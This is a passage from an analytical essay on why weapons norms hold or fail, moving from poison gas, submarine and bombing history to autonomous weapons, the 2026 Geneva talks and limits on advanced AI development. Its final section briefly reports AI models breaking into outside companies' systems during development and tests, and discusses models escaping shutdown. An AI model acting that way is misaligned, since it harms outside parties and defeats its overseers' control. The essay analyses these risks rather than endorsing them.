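Countries that could not retaliate fared worse. Italy had joined the 1925 Protocol, but from December 1935 its aircraft attacked Ethiopians with mustard gas. Italy called this a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities against captured Italian soldiers. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China. Scharre and Lamberth write that Japan used small amounts, whereas Watts describes repeated shelling that caused heavy casualties among soldiers and civilians. Watts's description fits the historical record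 better. Japan almost never used gas against American troops, who could have retaliated with much more of it.

This pattern looks like deterrence. Moral revulsion cannot explain Hitler's restraint, since his government was murdering people in gas chambers. Germany had invented nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed the Allies had them too. Germany held back even in early 1945, when it was close to destruction, but Allied bombers could still reach any of its cities.

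But military value alone would produce much the same pattern. Masks protect soldiers from most of the harm gas does, and countries too poor to make gas usually had few masks. If violating alone against a well-equipped enemy yields 4 points in the repeated game, permanent retaliation sustains restraint when the chance of another round is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. Against an enemy with neither masks nor gas, violating alone might yield 9, and without the threat of retaliation, only a moral cost of at least 6 points would prevent it. Because enemies without masks usually could not retaliate either, comparing Ethiopia with western Europe cannot show whether the greater temptation or the lack of a deterrent mattered.

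The political scientist Richard Price thinks both explanations miss something. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he asks why people put gas in a category of its own when flamethrowers and high explosives also kill horribly. He traces its stigma partly to the 1899 ban. Because delegates had outlawed gas before anyone depended on it, each later use counted as a violation that a government had to excuse. To win political support after the First World War, the American chemical industry exaggerated the power of gas, which frightened the public into wanting it banned. By 1939, in Price's account, leaders thought using gas crossed a line that using most other weapons did not.

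In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, also a political scientist, argues that an army's culture, meaning its settled ideas about how to fight, determines which weapons it prepares for and asks to use. Officers who planned for fast-moving offensives neglected gas because they thought it would slow their own troops, and they did not treat small incidents as a reason to start using it. In September 1939, for instance, Polish engineers mined a bridge with mustard gas and killed German soldiers. Germany complained but did not respond with gas.

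Winston Churchill ran into both obstacles. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas, and told them it was absurd to bring morality into it. The chiefs advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but gave up, complaining that he could not oppose "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". His dismissal of morality counts against Price, although his complaint suggests he expected moral opposition from others.

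The Pacific war comes closer to separating the explanations. American officers thought gas would work well against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, Japan had little ability to retaliate against Americans, and the United States had not ratified the 1925 Protocol. Yet President Franklin Roosevelt, who found gas repugnant, promised in 1943 that his country would not use it first, and American forces did not use it on Iwo Jima in 1945, where nearly 7,000 Americans died. This is the best wartime evidence for stigma, but it isn't conclusive, because American planners also worried that using gas in Asia might lead Germany to use it in Europe. Soon after Germany surrendered, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against Japanese strongpoints. Roosevelt had died by then, so either his death or the end of the German threat could explain the change.

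Britain planned to use gas first if Germany invaded. Its government evidently did not think that the stigma against gas or the 1925 Geneva Protocol should bind it when national survival was at stake. Germany never invaded, so it is unknown whether fear of retaliation would have stopped Britain from using gas.

### Gas since 1945

The Iran-Iraq War, which began in 1980, was the next major failure. Iraq had joined the 1925 Protocol, but in 1983 it began using mustard gas against Iranian infantry, many of whom had poor masks or none, and it later used nerve agents. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas extensively, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. UN investigators confirmed Iraq's attacks, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no penalty. In 1988 Iraq also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians. In 1991 Iraq had gas but did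 not use it against the American-led coalition, which had threatened severe retaliation.

Iran's restraint is harder to interpret because its leaders have said that their religion forbade them to retaliate with gas, but Iran also had little of it until late in the war.

The Iraqi attacks helped persuade governments to replace the Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and it allows no reservations. A party may not use gas even after an enemy has done so. It may prepare masks and ask for help, but it must punish the attacker by other means. The Convention defines a chemical weapon mostly by the purpose for which someone holds a toxic chemical, which closes the gap Germany found in 1915. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check factories and stockpiles, and in 2023 the United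 States destroyed the last stockpile that any party had declared.

Watts attributes the agreement to ban chemical weapons partly to the end of the Cold War, which made inspections acceptable. The major powers also had better weapons by then, so they gave up little. Moral feeling had not suddenly grown stronger. Gas can still be useful to these powers because it forces enemy soldiers into protective clothing, in which they move slowly and see badly. One study that Watts cites found that soldiers in this clothing made 17–23% more mental errors after seven hours in the heat. Scharre and Lamberth reason that far more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered. The record gives their argument some support, since by a count that Watts reports, gas appeared in only six of the hundreds of armed conflicts of the twentieth century, although most of the armies in those conflicts had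 no gas to use.

In August 2013, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. Within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it gave up the stockpile it declared. It later used chlorine, which has many civilian uses, and some sarin it had not declared. The American threat made the Syrian leader, Bashar al-Assad, surrender most of his stockpile, so Scharre and Lamberth go too far when they say he had no fear of retribution. But his victims could not retaliate in kind, and the American missile strikes of 2017 and 2018 were too limited to make using gas against his interests. He always denied using it, so even a government with no apparent scruples did not claim a right to use gas.

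Both Russia and Ukraine belong to the Convention. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025), Dutch and German intelligence agencies found that Russian troops' use of tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces, had become standard practice. Ukraine had by then attributed at least three deaths directly to chemical weapons, but many more soldiers died after gas drove them out of cover and into conventional fire.

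The OPCW has confirmed part of this. In November 2024 it found the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench (Arms Control Association), and it later found CS in all the grenades recovered from dugouts at two more positions (OPCW, 2025). It did not say which side was responsible (The Moscow Times, 2025). In November 2026 Ukraine completed its own investigation with the OPCW's help and blamed Russian troops (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Russia's envoy claimed that the investigation's report relied on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

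Ukraine now counts more than 14,000 cases since 2022. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that 34 countries and the European Union have called on Russia to stop. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

Drones have made gas more useful, because an operator can drop a gas grenade into a dugout without waiting for the wind or endangering his own side. Russia has mostly used tear gas, the agent that people find least shocking. The United States also used thousands of tons of CS, a tear gas, in Vietnam and argued that the 1925 Protocol did not cover such agents. The norm against the deadliest gases seems stronger than the norm against irritants, but the use of chloropicrin, which is more toxic than CS, shows that a government can move from irritants towards deadlier gases by small steps.

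### Two bargains that collapsed

Navies had long accepted that a warship must stop a merchant ship, search it and see its crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines made this rule much harder to follow, because a submarine on the surface is easy to ram or shell and has no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rule at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine chasing them, while still claiming that the crews were noncombatants. In February 1915 Germany answered the British blockade by declaring the waters around Britain a war zone. Germany agreed to a United States proposal that both sides restrict their submarines, but Britain refused it.

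Retaliation in kind could do little to restrain Germany here, because Britain depended on imports by sea and Germany, under blockade, had few merchant ships for British submarines to sink. After a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915 and killed over 1,000 people, protests from the neutral United States led Germany to limit its attacks. In December 1916, the head of the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would defeat Britain within five months, before American help could matter. Germany removed the limits early in 1917 but failed to defeat Britain in time.

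The major navies restated the old rule in 1930 and again in 1936, but it failed faster in the Second World War than in the First. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders. Britain took this as proof that Germany had abandoned the rule, and within weeks Germany was relaxing it. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

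The limits on bombing cities were more openly a bargain. When war began in 1939, Roosevelt asked each government to promise not to bomb civilians, on the understanding that its enemies would observe the same rule. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Warsaw heavily, and Poland had almost no means of retaliating. Hitler at first ordered restraint against Britain, which had a bomber force, and kept for himself any decision to attack civilians in reprisal.

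The two countries then widened their targets step by step, from ships to oil plants and railways, most of which were in or near cities. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Germany began the Blitz. By the end of the war, British bombers had destroyed large parts of more than 20 German cities. This is the accident problem in the repeated game, and neither side was willing to limit its punishment.

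Scharre and Lamberth think bombing escalated while gas did not because "no gas" is a simple limit that both sides can see, whereas a rule against bombing the wrong targets is a matter of degree. They add that governments could keep gas locked away, while pilots had to decide in the air. This agrees with Morrow's finding that rules hold best where a few commanders control the means of breaking them.

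Simplicity is only part of the explanation, because Britain also wanted to bomb Germany. After France fell, bombing was almost its only way to strike back, and the Royal Air Force had been preparing for it for years. On Legro's account, air forces and submarine crews already wanted to do what the limits forbade, so an accident gave them an opportunity, whereas nobody wanted the opportunity that accidents with gas created.

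### The cases compared

The table gives a rough judgement of each norm. "Value" means what the states that wanted to break the norm expected to gain, which can differ from what historians think they gained.

| Norm | Main reason given | Legal conditions | Could victims retaliate in kind? | Value given up | Substitutes | Enemy defects | Technology changes | Threat grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
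| Humane treatment of prisoners | Both | Many before 1929, few now | If they held captives | Low to moderate | Lawful questioning | Mixed | Hardly tested | Mixed |
| Exploding bullets | Cruelty | All belligerents must have joined | Yes | Very low | Ordinary bullets | Mostly held | Wording failed, purpose survived | Hardly tested |
| Expanding bullets | Cruelty | All belligerents must have joined | In Europe, not in colonies | Low in Europe | Pointed bullets | Held despite accusations in 1914 | Held, but wounds got worse | Held |
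| Blinding lasers | Cruelty | Binds parties towards one another | Probably | Low | Dazzlers, anti-sensor lasers | No confirmed case | Held so far | Hardly tested |
| Antipersonnel mines | Harm to civilians | None based on the enemy's conduct | If they kept or made mines | High near Russia, low elsewhere | Antivehicle mines, remotely fired charges | Failed in Ukraine, though Russia never joined | Hardly tested | Five states left |
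| Poison gas | Both | No first use from 1925, unconditional from 1993 | Great powers could, most actual victims could not | Moderate, high against troops without masks | Explosives, incendiaries | Failed in 1915, mixed since | Failed in 1915, under strain from drones | Held between great powers, failed in Iraq and Syria |
| Sparing merchant ships | Both | None based on reciprocity | Unequally | High | Few for weaker navies | Failed | Failed | Failed |
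| Not bombing cities | Both | Pledges of 1939 depended on the enemy | Britain and Germany could, Poland could not | High | Few for Britain after June 1940 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Military value predicts the extreme cases well. The norms against attacking merchant ships and cities required governments to give up what they saw as a way to win or survive, and both collapsed. The bans on certain bullets and lasers required them to give up little and have largely held. The stated reason for a norm predicts much less, since people condemned gas, mines, bullets and bombing as inhumane, yet the norms against them fared very differently.

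Military value alone does not explain the record for weapons that are useful but not decisive. Gas was similarly useful to Italy in Ethiopia and to the United States in the Pacific, but only Italy used it. Five governments left the mine ban treaty in 2025, although mines had become no more effective. With such weapons, a government's restraint seems to depend on whether the victim can retaliate, how strongly the government objects to the weapon and how frightened it is.

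Fear of the enemy's retaliation isn't the only thing that restrains armies at war. It can explain the restraint of Britain and Germany in 1939–40, and the great powers' restraint with gas, but not Britain's return to ordinary bullets against the Boers or Germany's restraint at sea in 1915–16, which came from fear of a neutral. Morrow's findings on joint ratification also suggest that an agreement's legal status affects its success, though Scharre and Lamberth think it has little or no bearing.

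### Why the comparison is weak

Eight norms is a very small sample, and the cases are not independent. The same 1899 conference produced the first bans on gas, expanding bullets and bombing from balloons, and many of the results come from the two world wars. A different American president in 1943, or better German navigation in August 1940, might have changed some of the entries.

Military value is difficult to judge too, because people tend to judge it after they know what happened. If armies comply with a ban, they may conclude that the weapon was never much use. Stigma can also reduce a weapon's value. An army that finds gas distasteful will not train with it or develop tactics for it, so gas will look useless to the next generation of officers. Low value is then partly a result of the norm, and treating it as a rival explanation understates the norm's effect.

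We also can't separate the two justifications cleanly, because half of the norms in the table had both from the start. People defended the norms on bullets and lasers almost entirely on grounds of cruelty, but these are also the norms that require states to give up the least military advantage. Their survival is therefore poor evidence that norms based on abhorrence last.

That overlap exists because diplomats mostly attempt bans where they expect to succeed. Nobody negotiated a ban on the machine gun, for example. The record therefore contains few moral prohibitions on weapons that states badly wanted, which are the cases that would show how far a moral objection alone can restrain states.

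## Which justification suits limits on AI weapons

Some weapons, such as ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, have selected and attacked targets without further human decision for decades. Most governments now want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters midway through the week of a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Supporters appeal to both intrinsic wrongness and mutual harm. Some argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Others fear that these weapons will start wars nobody wants, or spread to terrorists, and so endanger the states that built them.

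### The dignity argument

A soldier can understand what killing an enemy takes away and can choose to hold back, whereas a machine only matches sensor data to the description of a target. Supporters of the dignity argument conclude that letting a machine pick its own victim treats him as an object, however accurately it identifies him. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, calls the wider problem "digital dehumanisation". *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported on the August 2026 appeal and quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

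Pope Leo XIV emphasized responsibility. Catholic World News reported that on 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, but the world lacks institutions to put them into practice.

Campaigners at first relied more on the danger to civilians, arguing that machines could not distinguish civilians from fighters. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advised them to put dignity first. The dignity argument avoids three weaknesses of the argument about civilians. The civilian argument depends on current technology, so better sensors and software could invalidate it. It also gives governments a reason to improve the weapons instead of banning them, as engineers tried to do with self-destructing landmines.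 Finally, it does not cover enemy soldiers, whom an army may lawfully kill.

### Whether a more accurate machine would answer it

Philosophers disagree about what dignity requires. An artillery shell fired at a map reference kills people the gunner never sees, and armies consider it lawful. Dieter Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, doubts that autonomous weapons violate their victims' dignity in a way that other weapons do not. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, thinks the idea of dignity is too disputed to be the only basis for opposing them.

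In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) tries to save the argument by building on Nagel's view that hostility is a relation between persons. No person stands in that relation to the victim if the robot itself does the killing, but if the robot is only a tool, the commander who sent it does, just as he does when he orders a bombardment. Sparrow accepts that the objection then depends on what people conventionally regard as respectful, but he still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. However, conventions about respect can change as people get used to a weapon, so this version of the argument is less permanent than it appears.

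The other reply is that a more accurate machine might save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could behave better than a frightened soldier, because it does not have to shoot first to protect itself and does not want revenge. The United States also argued, in a paper before the Geneva conference, that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians if armies use it properly.

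Suppose that human operators kill ten civilians per hundred strikes and that autonomous weapons would kill four. Anyone who opposes the weapons on grounds of dignity must then accept six more civilian deaths per hundred strikes. A strict absolutist can accept this, but a government would find it hard to explain to the families of the dead. Opponents can reply that armies would carry out more strikes if each one required less labour. If armies carried out three times as many, autonomous weapons would kill twelve civilians for every ten that human operators had killed.

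Public opinion on autonomous weapons seems to depend more on accuracy than on dignity. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) studied a large sample of Americans and found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the machines made more errors than weapons operated by humans. They found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Many people's objections therefore seem to be conditional, as Chu found with the treatment of prisoners.

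### Accidents, speed and spread

People can accept the argument from mutual harm without agreeing about dignity. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. He based the idea on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly a thousand points within minutes. No authority can suspend a battle the way stock exchanges can suspend trading during a crash.

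Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The United States and Britain were allies and could resolve the incidents by talking directly. A similar mistake between two hostile states during a crisis would be harder to contain.

The risk also grows with the number of machines. Suppose the patrols of two rival states meet 200 times a year, and each meeting carries a one in 10,000 chance of an unintended attack. The chance of at least one such attack is about 2% in a year (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰) and about 18% in ten years. If each side has many more drones and they meet 2,000 times a year, the chance is about 18% every year, even though no machine has become less reliable.

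If half of that risk comes from each side's machines, one state can cut the ten-year figure in the first case from 18% to under 10% by keeping its own weapons under human control. It gains this safety even if its rival doesn't do the same, which is typical of shared danger. But it may lose the first engagement of a war because its people react too slowly. A government that fears defeat more than an accident will therefore probably automate its weapons.

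The evidence that autonomous weapons cause escalation is weaker than the reasoning. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, ran a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but a single game is little evidence of how often this would happen. Unmanned systems can also make a crisis easier to end. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, explaining that it might have killed 150 people over the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

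The danger that AI weapons will spread is easier to foresee. In a 2015 open letter, thousands of AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and would be cheap to mass-produce. But armed groups do not sign treaties, and they can combine a commercial drone with freely available software. A ban among states would do more to slow the production of specialised weapons than to stop improvised ones. Each government also bears only part of the harm from spread, so it has an incentive to leave restraint to others.

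### Human control over nuclear weapons

The argument from shared danger has succeeded most clearly with nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but China had not done so before the Lima meeting.

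A false alarm in September 1983 shows the reason for the norm. A Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that an attack would begin with so few and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A system that retaliated automatically might have started a nuclear war, which would have harmed the Soviet Union as much as the United States.

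This norm needs little trust or verification, because neither government gains much by secretly breaking it. Few leaders want to give up a decision as important as launching nuclear weapons. The exception is a state that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate in that situation, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to send the final order. A growing threat to a country's leadership or missiles could therefore make automation more attractive.

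The Lima statement is also brief, and it does not define human control or cover AI that helps detect an attack and recommend a response. A president with six minutes to decide might approve whatever the AI recommended. The principle of human control gained weight in the United States in December 2024, when Congress wrote it into American defence policy. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote suggests that a nuclear power can support human control as its own policy while resisting rules that others write for it.

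### Lasers as a precedent

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 Protocol on blinding lasers, because governments adopted it before any army had used the weapon in battle. Human Rights Watch made the case at length in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). In both debates, people found the weapon repugnant and worried about its spread. The Protocol also shows that the United States can change its position on a weapon within a few weeks.

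Crootof argued in the same year that the laser ban was a poor precedent. It covered one narrow class of device, armies kept the other lasers they found useful, and no army had built its war plans around blinding people. Autonomy differs on all three points. Engineers can add it to a drone, a missile, a ship or a tank. An army whose enemy can jam radio links may have no good substitute, and several armies already rely on it for defence. Rosert and Sauer similarly argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that a strategy borrowed from the campaigns against lasers, landmines and cluster munitions was unlikely to work.

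The war in Ukraine has widened these differences. A pilot normally steers an attack drone over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Both sides jam the radio links heavily, so engineers have built drones that, once the pilot has chosen a target, follow it by themselves for the last part of the flight. A human still decides to attack, but a software change could let the drone choose the target as well. Campaigners want to forbid that step, but it is where the military value lies.

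Fuller autonomy in combat is harder to document. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. These drones could attack without a link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that they had chosen their own targets on that occasion or killed anyone. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but that armies have not deployed them widely.

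Watts predicted the diplomatic result fairly well. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six traits and found that some favoured regulation and others resistance. He expected resistance to prevail, especially because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be. States now have more evidence that autonomy is useful, and this has made the major powers less willing to give it up.

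### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the laser Protocol, has 128 parties, which make decisions by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Forty-two states said in September 2025 that the group's draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed.

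The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without its operator intervening. It excludes a weapon if the person planning the attack has chosen the specific target and the time. According to the report, responsibility cannot pass to the machine, and armies should use these weapons under a responsible human command, limit where and for how long they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible.

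These are mostly ways of applying existing law. The Red Cross objected that the experts had failed to agree to ban either autonomous weapons that target people or those whose behaviour users cannot predict. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had also asked for both bans. A ban on targeting people follows naturally from the dignity argument, while a ban on unpredictable weapons can also rest on mutual harm, because such weapons endanger the army that uses them.

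On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the Convention's members to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Less than three weeks later, the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *No agreement to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compares the main proposals with the result:

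| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

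The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document immediately and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia objected to any negotiations. It blocked the conference's agenda on the opening day, and its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiate.

Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened during the last night. On Friday afternoon delegates were still discussing a "framework protocol". That night, the states that wanted a treaty made repeated concessions, until they were proposing an instrument that would be only partly binding. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and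 restrictions". Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been cut.

The mandate that the conference adopted on 21 November therefore requires the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but leaves open whether it will be legally binding. The instrument is to specify how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 they must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since they too work by consensus, any member can block that recommendation.

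The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate, while the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, told AFP that the next stage should clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now write a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. But it still requires consensus, so Russia and the United States have as much power over the result as they had before.

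Military value explains the pattern of support better than moral conviction does. Most of the 163 governments have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, while the United States, Russia and Israel make or use some. The majority may be sincere, but its votes are weak evidence of what it would sacrifice.

The majority could write a treaty without the objectors, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. Such a treaty might attach some stigma to the weapons even among states that stayed out, since the United States used very few mines for two decades without joining the mine ban. But five of Russia's neighbours left that ban because it bound them and not Russia, and the new treaty would have the same weakness.

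### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also refuse to supply a weapon, whatever its government decides. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, an AI model, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions. After the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

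The company kept to its position and lost government work as a result, and the designation discouraged defence contractors from using its products. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood.

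Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was conditional, although its refusal is often described as a moral one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. By this reasoning, the objection would end once a model was reliable enough. Rosert and Sauer's criticism of the argument about civilians therefore applies here too. Even so, a conditional principle can evidently lead a company to accept a large loss.

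The dispute limited the Pentagon very little. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military's classified networks, and said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the Pentagon can turn to another supplier, one company's objections restrain it only when competitors share them. The appeals court's reasoning also discourages suppliers from raising such objections, because a company that can restrict its model's military use risks the same designation.

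### Matching the reason to the limit

Retaliation in kind is a weak basis for limits on autonomous drones. Violations would be hard to detect, because two identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval. Investigators might not be able to tell who or what chose the target, even from the wreckage. False accusations would be easy to make, as they were with bullets in 1914. Because thousands of small units operate drones, the rule would also resemble those on prisoners and civilians, which Morrow found to have the worst records of compliance. And an enemy that retaliated by making its drones autonomous would often be doing what it already wanted to do.

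Shared danger is a better reason than intrinsic wrongness for limits on weapons that few commanders control and whose errors could start a large war. Human control over nuclear launch is one such limit. Rival navies could also agree on how far apart their unmanned ships must stay, or on a signal for calling them off. Each side would gain from these rules even without accepting that autonomous weapons are wrong, and could detect many violations by radar.

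That reasoning gives little protection to a soldier hunted across a field by a cheap drone. His death is unlikely to start a wider war, and the side that killed him suffers no harm from its own act. If anything protects him from an accurate, obedient machine, it will have to be the belief that no machine should make the choice to kill. Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, appealed to that belief three days after the conference, when she called on the UN Security Council to keep the conduct of hostilities within "the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Armies could build the belief into their routines by requiring a person's approval in the software, recording each approval and punishing operators who bypass it. But jamming gives them a strong reason to remove the requirement, and the surveys suggest that much of the public would accept its removal once the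 machines made fewer mistakes than people.

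## Which justification suits limits on developing advanced AI

An army can own a weapon for years without doing harm, so most rules on weapons cover their use. Limits on advanced AI would have to apply earlier, because a system could cause serious harm while its developer is still training or testing it. People worry most about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. Proposed limits range from outside audits of new models to a ban on building superintelligence.

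### Losing control as a shared danger

Developers train AI models to behave as intended, but their methods are imperfect. A powerful model that pursued its own goals and that nobody could shut down would endanger its builder along with everyone else. Small losses of control have already happened. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

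Outsiders suffered most of the harm from these accidents. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but a lawsuit is a small cost to a company of that size. Only a much larger disaster would hurt the developer as badly as everyone else. No such disaster has happened, so the argument from shared danger depends on estimates of risk.

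Suppose a developer would gain 10 points by racing to build a very powerful system and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If it races alone and creates a risk r of catastrophe, it gains on average only when 1,000 × r is less than 10, which means a risk below 1%. At a risk of 2%, its expected result is 10 − 20 = −10 points, so a selfish developer holds back.

Suppose a rival is already racing and has created that 2% risk. If joining the race increases the risk by half a percentage point, it adds 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points to the developer's expected loss and still brings a gain of 10. Racing is again in the developer's interest, even though it raises the total risk to 2.5%.

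| Expected result for one developer | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −20 |
| It races | −10 | −15 |

In the repeated game between armies, each side was tempted to break the rule first. In the game between AI developers, neither side wants to start the race, but each wants to join once the other has started. If the two developers trust each other and hold back, each gets 0, but if distrust leads both to race, each gets −15. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of −20(1 − q) and racing has an expected payoff of −10q − 15(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is greater than one third.

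That result requires both developers to accept the same estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks racing alone carries a risk of only 0.5% expects to gain 5 points from doing so, and races whatever anyone else does. Its more worried rival then does best to race too. The least worried developer in effect decides for all of them, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of believing the risk is below 1%, the chance that at least one races is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

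Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5%, but more than a third of respondents put it at 10% or higher. Others in the field dismiss the danger altogether.

The estimate that a second racer adds half a percentage point of risk is just as contentious. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one company paused for safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, a careful company adds very little risk by racing and may even reduce it. Critics reply that each well-funded competitor makes the others hurry. If joining added more than one percentage point, holding back would be the better choice even while a rival raced. Nobody can measure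 the added risk. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to prefer a low estimate.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about their beliefs, believing in a shared danger has not been enough to make them stop. The mutual-harm calculation predicts this as long as each of them expects the others to continue.

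### Deterrence by sabotage

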